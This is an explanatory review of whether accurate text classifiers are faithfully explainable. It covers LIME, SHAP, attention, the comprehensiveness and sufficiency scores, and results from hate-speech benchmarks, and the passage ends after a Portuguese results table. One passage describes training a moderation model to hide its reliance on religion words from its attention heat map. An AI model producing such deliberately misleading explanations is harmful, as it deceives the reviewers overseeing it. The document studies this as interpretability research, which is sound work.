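# Is the most accurate text classifier also the most faithfully explainable?

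## What is a faithful explanation of a text classifier's decision?

A text classifier is a computer model that assigns a piece of text to a category. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from wanted mail, and social networks use them to find comments that break their rules. For each text, the model computes a probability for every category, such as 0.92 for "offensive" and 0.08 for "not offensive". The most probable category normally becomes the label. The probabilities also matter because common tests of explanations measure how much they change when someone edits the text.

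Most strong classifiers are neural networks with many millions of parameters, and nobody can read the reason for a decision off the parameters. Researchers therefore build post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. The usual form is an attribution, which gives each word a score for how much it contributed to the decision. The highest-scoring words together make up a rationale. People can also mark rationales by highlighting the words that justify a label.

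### Accuracy, macro-F1 and leaderboards

Accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly. It can be misleading when one category is rare. If 50 out of 1,000 comments are offensive, a classifier that marks every comment "not offensive" is 95% accurate but catches none of the offensive ones.

Macro-F1 exposes that classifier. For each category, precision is the share of texts with that predicted label that really belong to the category, and recall is the share of the category's texts that the classifier finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all *n* categories. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection*, writes it in a form that is easy to compute:

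$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{2P_iR_i}{P_i+R_i} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_i \frac{\text{correct}(i)}{\text{predicted}(i)+\text{actual}(i)}$$

Here *predicted(i)* is the number of texts the classifier puts in category *i*, *actual(i)* is the number that belong there, and *correct(i)* is the number it correctly puts there. The classifier that flags nothing gets an F1 of 0 for offensive comments and 0.974 for the others, so its macro-F1 is 0.487.

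Researchers often choose macro F1 to treat all categories equally, but Opitz shows that it does so only loosely, because the precision for one category depends on how common the others are. Two different formulas are also called macro F1. In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) found that the other formula, which averages precision and recall before combining them, gives heavily biased classifiers overly high scores and can even reverse a ranking. They recommend the formula above.

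*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) defines a leaderboard as any ranking of models by performance on a shared benchmark, where every model is tested on the same held-out data. It criticizes most leaderboards for considering only the value of a model's predictions. The model's size, energy use, speed and fairness do not affect its rank, however much they matter to the people who run it. The paper does not list faithful explanation, but these leaderboards ignore that too. Two classifiers that give identical labels on the test set get the same rank, regardless of what produced those labels.

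### How LIME and SHAP score words

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the inside of a classifier. It works from inputs and outputs alone:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the category in question.
3. Give each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original, so that a copy with two words missing counts for more than one with twenty missing.
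4. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which words are present, using at most *K* words.

The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions. In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

where *f(z)* is the classifier's probability for copy *z*, *z′* is the list of words present in that copy, and the weight π shrinks with distance from the original text *x*. The linear model only has to match the classifier in the neighbourhood of one text, a property that Ribeiro and colleagues call local fidelity. They are open about the limit of the approach. If the classifier behaves in a highly non-linear way even in that neighbourhood, there may be no faithful linear explanation to find. The size of the leftover error on the copies gives some warning of this.

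SHAP starts from a problem in game theory: how should players who won a prize together divide it? Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the words as players and the classifier's output as the prize. A word's contribution depends on which other words are already there, so SHAP averages it over all possible subsets of the others. For word *i* in a text with the set of words *F*, the Shapley value is

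$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the change in the output when word *i* is added to the subset *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all word orderings in which exactly the words in *S* come before *i*.

The two-word comment "not stupid" shows how Shapley values work. Suppose a classifier puts the probability of "offensive" at 0.10 for an empty text, 0.10 for "not" alone, 0.90 for "stupid" alone and 0.30 for both words. Adding "stupid" to an empty text raises the probability by 0.80, and adding it to "not" raises it by 0.20, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.50. Adding "not" to an empty text leaves the probability unchanged, and adding it to "stupid" lowers it by 0.60, so its Shapley value is −0.30. The two values sum to 0.20, which is the difference in probability between the full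 comment and the empty text. Deleting one word at a time from the full comment would instead give "stupid" 0.20 and "not" −0.60, which sum to −0.40.

Lundberg and Lee call this adding-up property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy it and two other conditions: a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof determines how to divide the credit only after someone has decided what it means for a word to be absent. Most classifiers cannot accept a text with words missing, so SHAP approximates the missing part, for instance by averaging over values from the training data.

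Computing the sum exactly is also impractical for ordinary texts, since a 20-word comment has more than a million subsets. Lundberg and Lee's practical version, Kernel SHAP, samples subsets and fits a weighted linear model to them, much as LIME does. LIME's weights are based on a rule of thumb, while Kernel SHAP uses the only weighting for which the regression recovers the Shapley values. Both methods remain in everyday use. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), for example, applies them to large language models after removing some of their attention layers.

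### The dispute over attention weights

Attention is a component of many neural networks that gives each word a weight, with the weights summing to one, and then uses those weights to average the network's internal representations of the words. The network produces the weights with every prediction, so getting them takes no extra computation, and for some years researchers commonly displayed them as a heat map of what the model "looked at".

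Jain and Wallace (2019) tested that habit in two ways in *Attention is not Explanation*. They first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word's input, and the change in output when the word is deleted. Agreement was modest in recurrent networks, which read a text in sequence. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the agreement between attention and gradients was about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both.

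Jain and Wallace's other test searched for different attention weights that would not change the prediction. In one negative review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the trained model's attention was on "waste", but they found a set of weights concentrated on "was" that produced the same output, 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed that output by a median of only 0.006. They argued that if attention to either word produces the same output, a heat map highlighting "waste" is misleading.

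Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding about weak agreement but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and adjusted them separately for each text, which made it much easier to reach the same output with different weights. No trained model had produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

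Their own experiments gave mixed results. On two news-topic tasks, a network with all its attention weights fixed to be equal did almost as well as the normal one, so learning the weights added little there. On a clinical task, recognising diabetes from hospital discharge notes, they fed attention weights from a trained network into a much simpler model. The simple model reached an F1 of 0.753 with these weights, against 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal weights. The trained network's attention had evidently captured something about which words matter. They also trained a network to imitate the original's predictions with different attention, and its weights gave the simple model an F1 of only 0.503. On another clinical task, telling acute from chronic anaemia, weights from such a network worked as well as the original's.

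The debate has continued since. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the replies and reports that the answer varies with the task. Attention seems most informative in tasks that depend on syntax. For tasks with a single input text, such as sentiment classification, the survey cites work that compares attention to a simple gate. Most text classifiers take a single input text, so this counts against using attention to explain them. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested seven language models and found that attention beat gradients on short film-review sentences, but the results varied with the model and the method of removing words. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the matter as contested. Attention weights are most safely treated as a candidate explanation that needs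 the same testing as any other.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that earlier work often failed to distinguish. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind the model's prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and an explanation can have either quality without the other.

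An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes a technique from Pruthi and colleagues that trains a classifier to put little attention on a list of "impermissible" words while still using them to decide. A moderation model trained this way could flag comments because they name a religion, while its heat map highlighted only insults. A reviewer would find the map reasonable, even though it would misrepresent why the model flagged the comments.

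Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of the opposite case, an explanation that looks absurd but describes the classifier well. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction pointed to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion but appear in email headers, which the model had learned from. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone who rejected the explanation because it didn't look sensible would have missed the model's reliance on headers.

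Jacovi and Goldberg are more concerned about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. They conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether the explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better user performance does not prove faithfulness either. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the model even though the highlights were meaningless.

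Measurements support treating an explanation's faithfulness and its overlap with human rationales as separate properties. Basu and Chakraborty compared the two for three language models on a task of judging how two sentences relate, and found correlations below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak relationship but are unlikely to have missed a strong one.

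Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, not a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, which means that someone who looks hard enough will always find an input where the two disagree. Using such counterexamples to prove methods "unfaithful" therefore teaches little. They suggest studying how the degree of faithfulness varies across regions of the input and across models and tasks. A method might be faithful enough for one model but not for another, and ranking classifiers by how faithfully a method explains them makes sense only if this is possible.

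### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most widely used scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), who proposed them in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales. Let *m(x)ⱼ* be the probability that the model gives to its predicted category *j* for the full text *x*, and let *r* be the rationale. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x\setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

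Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability after deleting the rationale. A large fall suggests that the prediction depended on those words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall in probability when only the rationale is kept. Despite the name, lower is better, because a small fall suggests that those words were enough.

Take an invented comment, "You are an idiot and nobody wants you here", which a classifier labels offensive with probability 0.92. Three explanation methods return three rationales:

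| Rationale | Probability after deleting it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| idiot, nobody, wants | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.94 | −0.02 |
| are, and, here | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The word "idiot" is almost enough to produce the decision by itself, so its sufficiency is good. Its comprehensiveness is middling because the rest of the comment is also hostile, and the classifier still leans towards "offensive" without the insult. Adding "nobody" and "wants" covers the remaining evidence. The negative sufficiency means that the classifier gives "offensive" a slightly higher probability on these three words than on the whole comment. The last rationale has poor sufficiency and poor comprehensiveness.

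Deleting three words usually does more damage than deleting one, so rationales must be the same length to be compared fairly. DeYoung and colleagues take as many top-scoring words as human annotators marked on average in that dataset. They also offer a version that averages over several lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, and they score random rankings of the words as a baseline. On film reviews, LIME's averaged comprehensiveness was 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random rankings, so a score that looks small can still be well above chance. Both scores depend on damaged texts unlike anything in the training data, and some of the fall in probability may come from the damage itself.

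### Comparing methods and comparing models

Researchers can use these scores to determine which explanation method is most faithful for a given model, or which model a given method explains most faithfully. Discussions of explainability often shift from one question to the other.

The film-review figures above come from a comparison of explanation methods, in which DeYoung and colleagues kept one classifier for each dataset and varied only the way of scoring its words. On film reviews, attention reached a comprehensiveness of 0.129, gradients 0.142 and LIME 0.187, but attention agreed best with the human rationales. F1 was 0.970 in every row because the classifier was the same. Such a table can help someone choose an explanation tool, but it doesn't show whether a more accurate classifier would be easier or harder to explain. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*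 (2026) uses the same design to compare LIME, two SHAP-type methods and one-word-at-a-time deletion on one small model.

To compare models, a researcher has to change the classifier while keeping the explanation method, the texts and the rationale length fixed. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) do this in *HateXplain*, which reports accuracy, macro-F1, plausibility and faithfulness for several hate-speech classifiers.

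Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, varied both the model and the explanation method, using three types of neural network and nine variants of explanation methods. They measured faithfulness by masking more and more of the top-ranked words and tracking the loss in performance. Gradient-based techniques performed best, whereas DeYoung and colleagues had found LIME more comprehensive than gradients, so no single method is best in every case. The small convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of words, had the highest faithfulness scores under seven of the nine variants, but the Transformer, a larger and more complex network, had the best F1.

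Whether the most accurate classifier is also the most faithfully explainable is a question about models, but any answer depends on the explanation method used. A low faithfulness score for a classifier under LIME means that LIME approximates that classifier badly, and another method may do better.

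## Why does high accuracy not guarantee faithful explanations?

A classifier's accuracy depends only on the labels it gives to the texts in the test set, while its faithfulness scores depend on how it responds to altered versions of those texts. A classifier can label a full comment correctly and still respond in almost any way to the many shorter versions made by deleting words.

An explanation's format can also limit how faithful it is. Most explanations of text classifiers are short lists of words, which can't express some behaviour, even when the rule behind it is simple. For example, if either of two words would have been enough for a prediction, highlighting one or both doesn't show this.

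### Two classifiers that always agree

Take a comment that contains two insults, and two classifiers that respond only to the number of insults:

| Insults present | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Two | 0.90 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both models label a text offensive if it contains at least one insult. They give the same label on every input, so they have the same accuracy and macro-F1 on any test set.

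Suppose the rationale is one of the two insults. Deleting it leaves the other insult, and Model A still gives 0.90, so its comprehensiveness is 0. Model A also gives 0.90 when only the rationale is kept, so its sufficiency is 0 too. Model B falls from 1.00 to 0.55 in both cases, so it scores 0.45 on both metrics. Model B therefore looks more faithfully explained on comprehensiveness, and Model A on sufficiency.

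A model scores well on comprehensiveness when it depends on rationale words that nothing else in the text can replace, and on sufficiency when it reaches nearly the same probability from the rationale alone as from the full text. If the rationale included both insults, the two models would score much more alike, with sufficiency of 0 for both and comprehensiveness of 0.80 for A and 0.90 for B.

The same conflict can arise between two explanations of a single model. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders, but they don't conclude that one of the scores is wrong. They argue that the general demand for faithfulness doesn't settle which comparisons should count, and that whoever picks a score has to justify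 it by what the explanation is for. Comprehensiveness is relevant to a user who wants to know whether the comment would have stayed up without a certain word, while sufficiency is relevant to one who wants to know whether that word alone would have got it removed.

A little algebra shows what separates the models. Write *m(∅)* for the probability on an empty text. Then

$$\text{comp}+\text{suff} = \big[m(x)-m(\varnothing)\big] + \big[m(x)+m(\varnothing)-m(r)-m(x\setminus r)\big]$$

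The second bracket is zero if the rationale and the rest of the text contribute independently, as in Model B. It is negative if they duplicate each other (−0.80 for Model A) and positive if each needs the other to have an effect. Jacovi and Goldberg list independent contributions among the assumptions behind heat-map explanations, but are careful not to endorse this assumption.

### Redundant evidence

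Real comments and reviews often make the same point several times. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) tested this by removing words from human rationales and tracking sufficiency. The rationales for film reviews and comments containing personal attacks stayed sufficient after losing some of their words, which suggests that many of the words were redundant or irrelevant.

When words in a text are redundant, it is unclear which explanation is right, even to someone who can read the model's code. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy sentiment model that returns 0.7 if a review contains "nice" and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the model returns 0.7. One correct explanation is "nice" alone, because the model never checks for "good". Shapley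 values give "nice" 0.4 and "good" 0.3, which is also correct in a sense, because the model would have returned 0.6 for "good" if "nice" had been missing.

Accuracy is a poor guide to how much a classifier relies on repeated evidence. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained four classifiers on long film reviews, with accuracies between 92% and 95%. They then masked words in SHAP's order of importance until the label changed. The classifier built on the language model BERT changed its label after losing 10% of the words on average. The one built on RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four, needed 19%. RoBERTa may have drawn on more of the repeated praise or criticism, or SHAP may have ranked its words less well, and the percentage of words masked doesn't show which.

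### Words that act together

Negation and irony create the opposite problem. A classifier that has learned to recognise the sarcastic comment "Great work, genius" might give 0.90 if "great" and "genius" are both present and 0.10 otherwise. Neither word raises the output on its own, so each should get a score of 0, but the two scores should also add up to 0.80, which is impossible. A one-word rationale scores 0.80 on both measures, which is very good for comprehensiveness and very bad for sufficiency.

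SHAP splits the credit and gives each word 0.40. It gives the same scores under Model A, where either insult is enough. Camburu and colleagues make the general point that a reader can't tell from Shapley values alone whether a model needs both words or only one.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies how far this limits models that predict by adding up one score per feature. For every possible set of features, they measure the gap between the summed scores and the true effect of inserting the set, then add up the gaps. They prove that for certain simple functions in which features multiply each other, no choice of scores can bring this total below a certain bound. The bound they computed grows exponentially with the number of features, but so does the number of sets, so the error on a typical set need not get worse. Scoring groups of features removes the problem, because a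 polynomial with *m* terms needs at most *m* groups for zero error. In the sarcastic comment, one score of 0.80 for the pair "great" and "genius" is exact.

Interactions between words can also make an explanation credit words that played no part in the decision. Another of Camburu and colleagues' toy models scores only the smell of a beer, using whichever sentiment words are closer to "smell" than to another aspect such as taste. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", it uses "peculiar" and returns −0.3. The Shapley value of "Tastes" is 0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar". When SHAP removes "Tastes", the model applies "horrible" to "smell" and the score drops to −1, so SHAP credits "Tastes" with preventing a drop that can happen only when words are removed from the text.

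### Equally accurate models that rely on different words

Training a neural network depends partly on a random seed, which determines the starting values of the new layers, the order of the training texts and which neurons are switched off at each step. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues trained the French language model CamemBERT 200 times to separate news articles from opinion pieces, changing only the seed. The 100 most accurate versions scored between 95.4% and 96.6% on 1,000 test articles, a spread too small to be statistically significant.

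Researchers explained the predictions of 100 retrained models with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output and passes credit back through the network to the words. LRP always gives the same result for the same model and text, so any variation had to come from the training. For two short news texts to which all the models gave the same label, the researchers compared the explanations from 50 models with those from the other 50. The correlation was 0.15 for one text and 0.42 for the other, where 1 would mean identical explanations. On one article, the explanations for two of the models highlighted mainly punctuation and conjunctions, while those for a third highlighted "parties", "government" and "the European Union".

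Two texts are a small sample, but a follow-up, *Explanation Variability in Text Classification* (Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues, 2026), used ten excerpts and 100 models trained with different random seeds. All 100 models agreed on the label for eight of the ten excerpts, but they agreed much less on which word mattered most. The 42 people who highlighted the same excerpts agreed more on the top word. Across all the words, the models' explanations correlated with the average explanation at about 0.6 to 0.8 for news and 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion. These figures look better than the earlier ones partly because an average is smoother than any single explanation.

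Explanations of English classifiers vary as well. Zafar and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in the starting values of their final layers. In texts that both models labeled the same way, they compared the quarter of words ranked most important for each model. They measured overlap as the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either set. Over four datasets, four language models and four explanation methods, it ranged from 35% to 82%. With SHAP it averaged 65%, so roughly four-fifths of each model's top words were also in the other's.

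Such differences have two possible causes. The retrained models may rely on different words, in which case faithful explanations should differ, as they should for Models A and B. Or the explanation method may describe some of the models badly. Jacovi and Goldberg note that many tests of faithfulness assume that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, and so treat different explanations as evidence against the method. Models A and B are a counterexample to that assumption.

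Another of Zafar and colleagues' tests suggests that the explanation method is sometimes the problem. They erased what a trained model's final layers had learned by resetting them to random values, then compared the explanations from before and after. With simple gradients, the overlap was 69%, about the same as the 68% between two properly trained models, so those heat maps evidently depended little on what the final layers had learned. SHAP did much better, with an overlap of 29% after the reset, compared with 65% between trained models.

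Architecture may affect explanations more than the random seed does. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, found that explanations for several image models were fairly stable across seeds, but agreement between architectures was generally weak even when they predicted equally well. Such disagreement also complicates explaining ensembles, whose members may reach the same prediction in different ways.

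### Faithful explanations of bad reasons

A model can also be easy to explain faithfully because its reasoning is crude. Suppose a moderation classifier gives 0.90 to any comment that names a certain religion and 0.10 to everything else. It may score well on a test set where most comments naming that religion are hateful. The name of the religion, as a one-word rationale, gets a comprehensiveness of 0.80 and a sufficiency of 0. Models A and B respond to actual insults, but Model A has the same sufficiency with a comprehensiveness of 0, and Model B is worse on both scores.

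The explanation is still useful here because it shows the moderation team what is wrong with the classifier, much as LIME revealed that Ribeiro and colleagues' religion classifier relied on email headers. But a high faithfulness score does not mean that the classifier's reason is a good one.

An experiment by Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, comes close to this case, though they didn't design it to study shortcuts. They built 10,000 ten-word sentences in which one class always contained the name "John" and the other always contained "James". A hundred retrained models all reached 100% accuracy, and their LRP explanations were almost identical, with high relevance only for the name. Because one word determined the label, the models were accurate and their explanations were stable and, as far as anyone can tell, faithful.

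Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. Accuracy could still be perfect, but explanations for that class became less stable, with an average correlation of about 0.7. LRP can only score words that are in the text, while the label depended on a word being absent. Many "not offensive" decisions in moderation are probably similar, since a comment is often acceptable because it contains nothing objectionable.

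### The supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability

Nothing so far supports the older, stronger claim that people must give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. Models A and B are equally accurate and differ only in their faithfulness scores, and the "John" classifiers had perfect accuracy and a one-word explanation.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Rudin argues that for structured data with meaningful features, simple models such as logistic regression often do as well as neural networks once the data is properly prepared. In one project Rudin cites, on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but understanding the models let the team correct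 the data and improve performance significantly. Rudin also reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use.

Rudin also objects to post-hoc explanations themselves. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Rudin expects any explanation simpler than the model to be wrong somewhere, and adds that an explanation can match the model's predictions while using different features. If a model uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, an explanation based on race could match its predictions well but be wrong about which features it uses.

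The later survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats that there is no evidence of a general trade-off, but accepts that very small models almost always lose some accuracy. Rudin's argument is also harder to apply to text than to tables of criminal records, because individual words are poor features for detecting irony or tone. In the French news experiment, a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, such as the share of adjectives and question marks, gave the same explanation every time but was only 88.9% accurate, at least 6.5 percentage points below the 100 best neural models. Adding features taken from the neural models' explanations narrowed the gap but did not close it. In this comparison, choosing the interpretable model meant losing accuracy, though someone might still build a better one.

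Interpretable models also need to be checked for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that researchers once regarded attention as inherently interpretable, and they want models considered interpretable to face the same tests as any other. In the French logistic regression, two of the 19 features, including average word length, describe the whole article, so a word-by-word heat map cannot show them.

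### What the impossibility results imply

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular attribution methods can be useless for predicting how a model will respond to a change. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. The first is local accuracy, the adding-up property of Shapley values. The second is that a feature gets the score it would get alone if it doesn't interact with others. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

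Suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses, for example that raising a feature slightly raises the output or that it lowers it. For any test based only on the attribution,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where the two terms are the worst-case rates of correctly recognising each hypothesis. Random guessing does equally well. The proof works by construction: for any attribution value and any behaviour near the input, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one with both. Two models can therefore have the same attribution and opposite behaviour.

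The theorem is about the worst case in a class of models, so it doesn't show that SHAP is wrong about a particular classifier. It doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients. It also assumes features that can take more than a few values, whereas a word is either present or deleted. But the ambiguity still arises with words. SHAP gives the same score, 0.40, to each insult under Model A and to each word of the sarcastic comment, yet deleting one insult changes nothing and deleting "genius" lowers the probability by 0.80.

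Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but no text datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all of the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) reaches a related result for tabular data. The paper calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced it. SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general, but it becomes informative if the user already knows the tree is shallow. Gradients become informative if the user knows the model's output changes slowly and smoothly. An explanation can also become informative if its provider guarantees that it holds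 for a neighbourhood of inputs.

Both results concern how complicated a model might be, not how accurate it is, and an accurate model can be simple if the task is simple. Bilodeau and colleagues show that we can still learn about a complicated model by querying it directly, which can answer the questions that attributions can't. In their example, which assumes a limit on how sharply the model's output can change, about 20,000 queries detect more than 90% of cases in which a model is sensitive to any of ten features, with no false alarms. Two queries are enough to find out whether deleting a single word from a comment changes its label.

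## When single models are compared, is the most accurate one the most faithfully explained?

Published comparisons disagree, and the answer often depends on which faithfulness score is used, even within one table. Most of the evidence comes from research on hate speech, where several datasets include human rationales and papers often report comprehensiveness and sufficiency alongside accuracy. In these tables, the most accurate model usually ranks first on comprehensiveness but often ranks last or nearly last on sufficiency. The main exception on comprehensiveness is a Portuguese dataset from 2025. The tables themselves are worth reading because several abstracts describe them in ways the numbers don't support.

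### HateXplain and HateInsights

For HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. They also highlighted the tokens (words or pieces of words) that justified a hateful or offensive label, about 5.5 per post. The researchers trained six classifiers, ranging from a plain recurrent network to BERT, and two of the six also learned from the highlighted tokens. The rationale for a model's prediction was the five tokens that LIME scored highest.

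| Model | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness (LIME) | Sufficiency (LIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained with rationales | 0.698 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| BERT | 0.690 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| Recurrent with attention, trained with rationales | 0.629 | 0.343 | −0.075 |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 0.627 | 0.316 | −0.082 |
| Recurrent with attention | 0.621 | 0.308 | −0.075 |
| Recurrent | 0.595 | 0.421 | −0.051 |

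In the table, the two BERT models take the first two places on both accuracy and comprehensiveness. For comprehensiveness, this is nearly the opposite of the abstract's claim that even models that classify very well do not score high on plausibility and faithfulness. Only the plain recurrent network ranks very differently on the two measures, coming last on accuracy but third on comprehensiveness. The most accurate model beats ordinary BERT by only about 15 of roughly 1,900 test posts, but both are at least six percentage points more accurate than the other four.

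The sufficiency results fit the abstract better, since the two BERT models score worst. The practical difference is small, because BERT loses less than one percentage point of probability when it is given only the five tokens. The other four networks are more confident with the five tokens than with the whole post.

The most accurate model does worse when explanations come from attention instead of LIME. Its sufficiency of 0.160 is the worst in the table, and it loses first place on comprehensiveness, with 0.424 against 0.447 for ordinary BERT. Among the four models that have attention, sufficiency gets worse as accuracy rises.

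The abstract's pessimism is easiest to defend for plausibility, which measures agreement with people rather than faithfulness. The attention of the recurrent network trained with rationales matched the human highlights with a token-level F1 of 0.506, against 0.411 for the leader's attention. Mathew and colleagues give no scores for randomly chosen tokens, so it is hard to tell whether a comprehensiveness of 0.500 is good.

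In *Understanding hate speech*, Arshad and Shahzad (2024) repeated the design in Urdu. Their dataset, HateInsights, has about 11,800 posts with the same three kinds of label, and university students highlighted the rationales. They fine-tuned three language models and explained each with SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients.

| Model | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness (SHAP / LIME / gradients) | Sufficiency (SHAP / LIME / gradients) |
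|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.95 | 0.74 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.07 / 0.12 / 0.13 |
| FinBERT | 0.84 | 0.69 / 0.43 / 0.59 | 0.02 / 0.08 / 0.02 |
| BERT-Hinglish | 0.81 | 0.09 / −0.07 / 0.05 | −0.37 / −0.003 / −0.01 |

This abstract, too, reports that excellent classifiers give "suboptimal" results on explanation. But XLM-RoBERTa ranks first on comprehensiveness under SHAP and LIME, and second under integrated gradients. It ranks last on sufficiency under all three methods, the same split as in HateXplain.

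BERT-Hinglish has the best sufficiency in the table, although it was trained on Hindi written in Latin letters and the posts are in Urdu script. Keeping only the words that SHAP ranks highest raises its probability by 0.37. But deleting those words lowers the probability by only 0.09, and few people would call an explanation faithful when removing its words has so little effect.

There are other reasons to read the Urdu paper with care. Arshad and Shahzad treat higher sufficiency as better, but under DeYoung and colleagues' definition lower is better. Their conclusion also reports an F1 of 92% for an ensemble called DeepHateExplainer, which does not appear in the results table.

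### HateBRXplain: the most accurate model scores low

*HateBRXplain* (Salles, Vargas and Benevenuto, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that the most accurate model can be less faithfully explained than a less accurate one. Its dataset contains 7,000 Instagram comments from the accounts of Brazilian politicians. Half of the comments are offensive, and two annotators highlighted the offensive passages in those 3,500.

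Salles and colleagues fine-tuned four models: BERTimbau, a version of BERT for Brazilian Portuguese; DistilBERTimbau, a smaller network trained to imitate BERTimbau; PTT5, a larger Portuguese model with a different architecture; and mBERT, which covers 104 languages. They trained each model on 80% of the comments, used 10% to choose settings, and tested on the remaining 10%, or 700 comments. They then applied LIME and SHAP to 350 random offensive comments.

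| Model | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness (LIME / SHAP) | Sufficiency (LIME / SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTimbau | 110 | 0.916 | 0.590 / 0.646 | 0.024 / 0.022 |
| PTT5 | 220 | 0.904 | 0.565 / 0.616 | 0.002 / 0.008 |
| DistilBERTimbau | 66 | 0.900 | 0.941 / 0.948 | 0.012 / 0.011 |
| mBERT | 110 | 0.874 | 0.881 / 0.932 | 0.013 / 0.017 |

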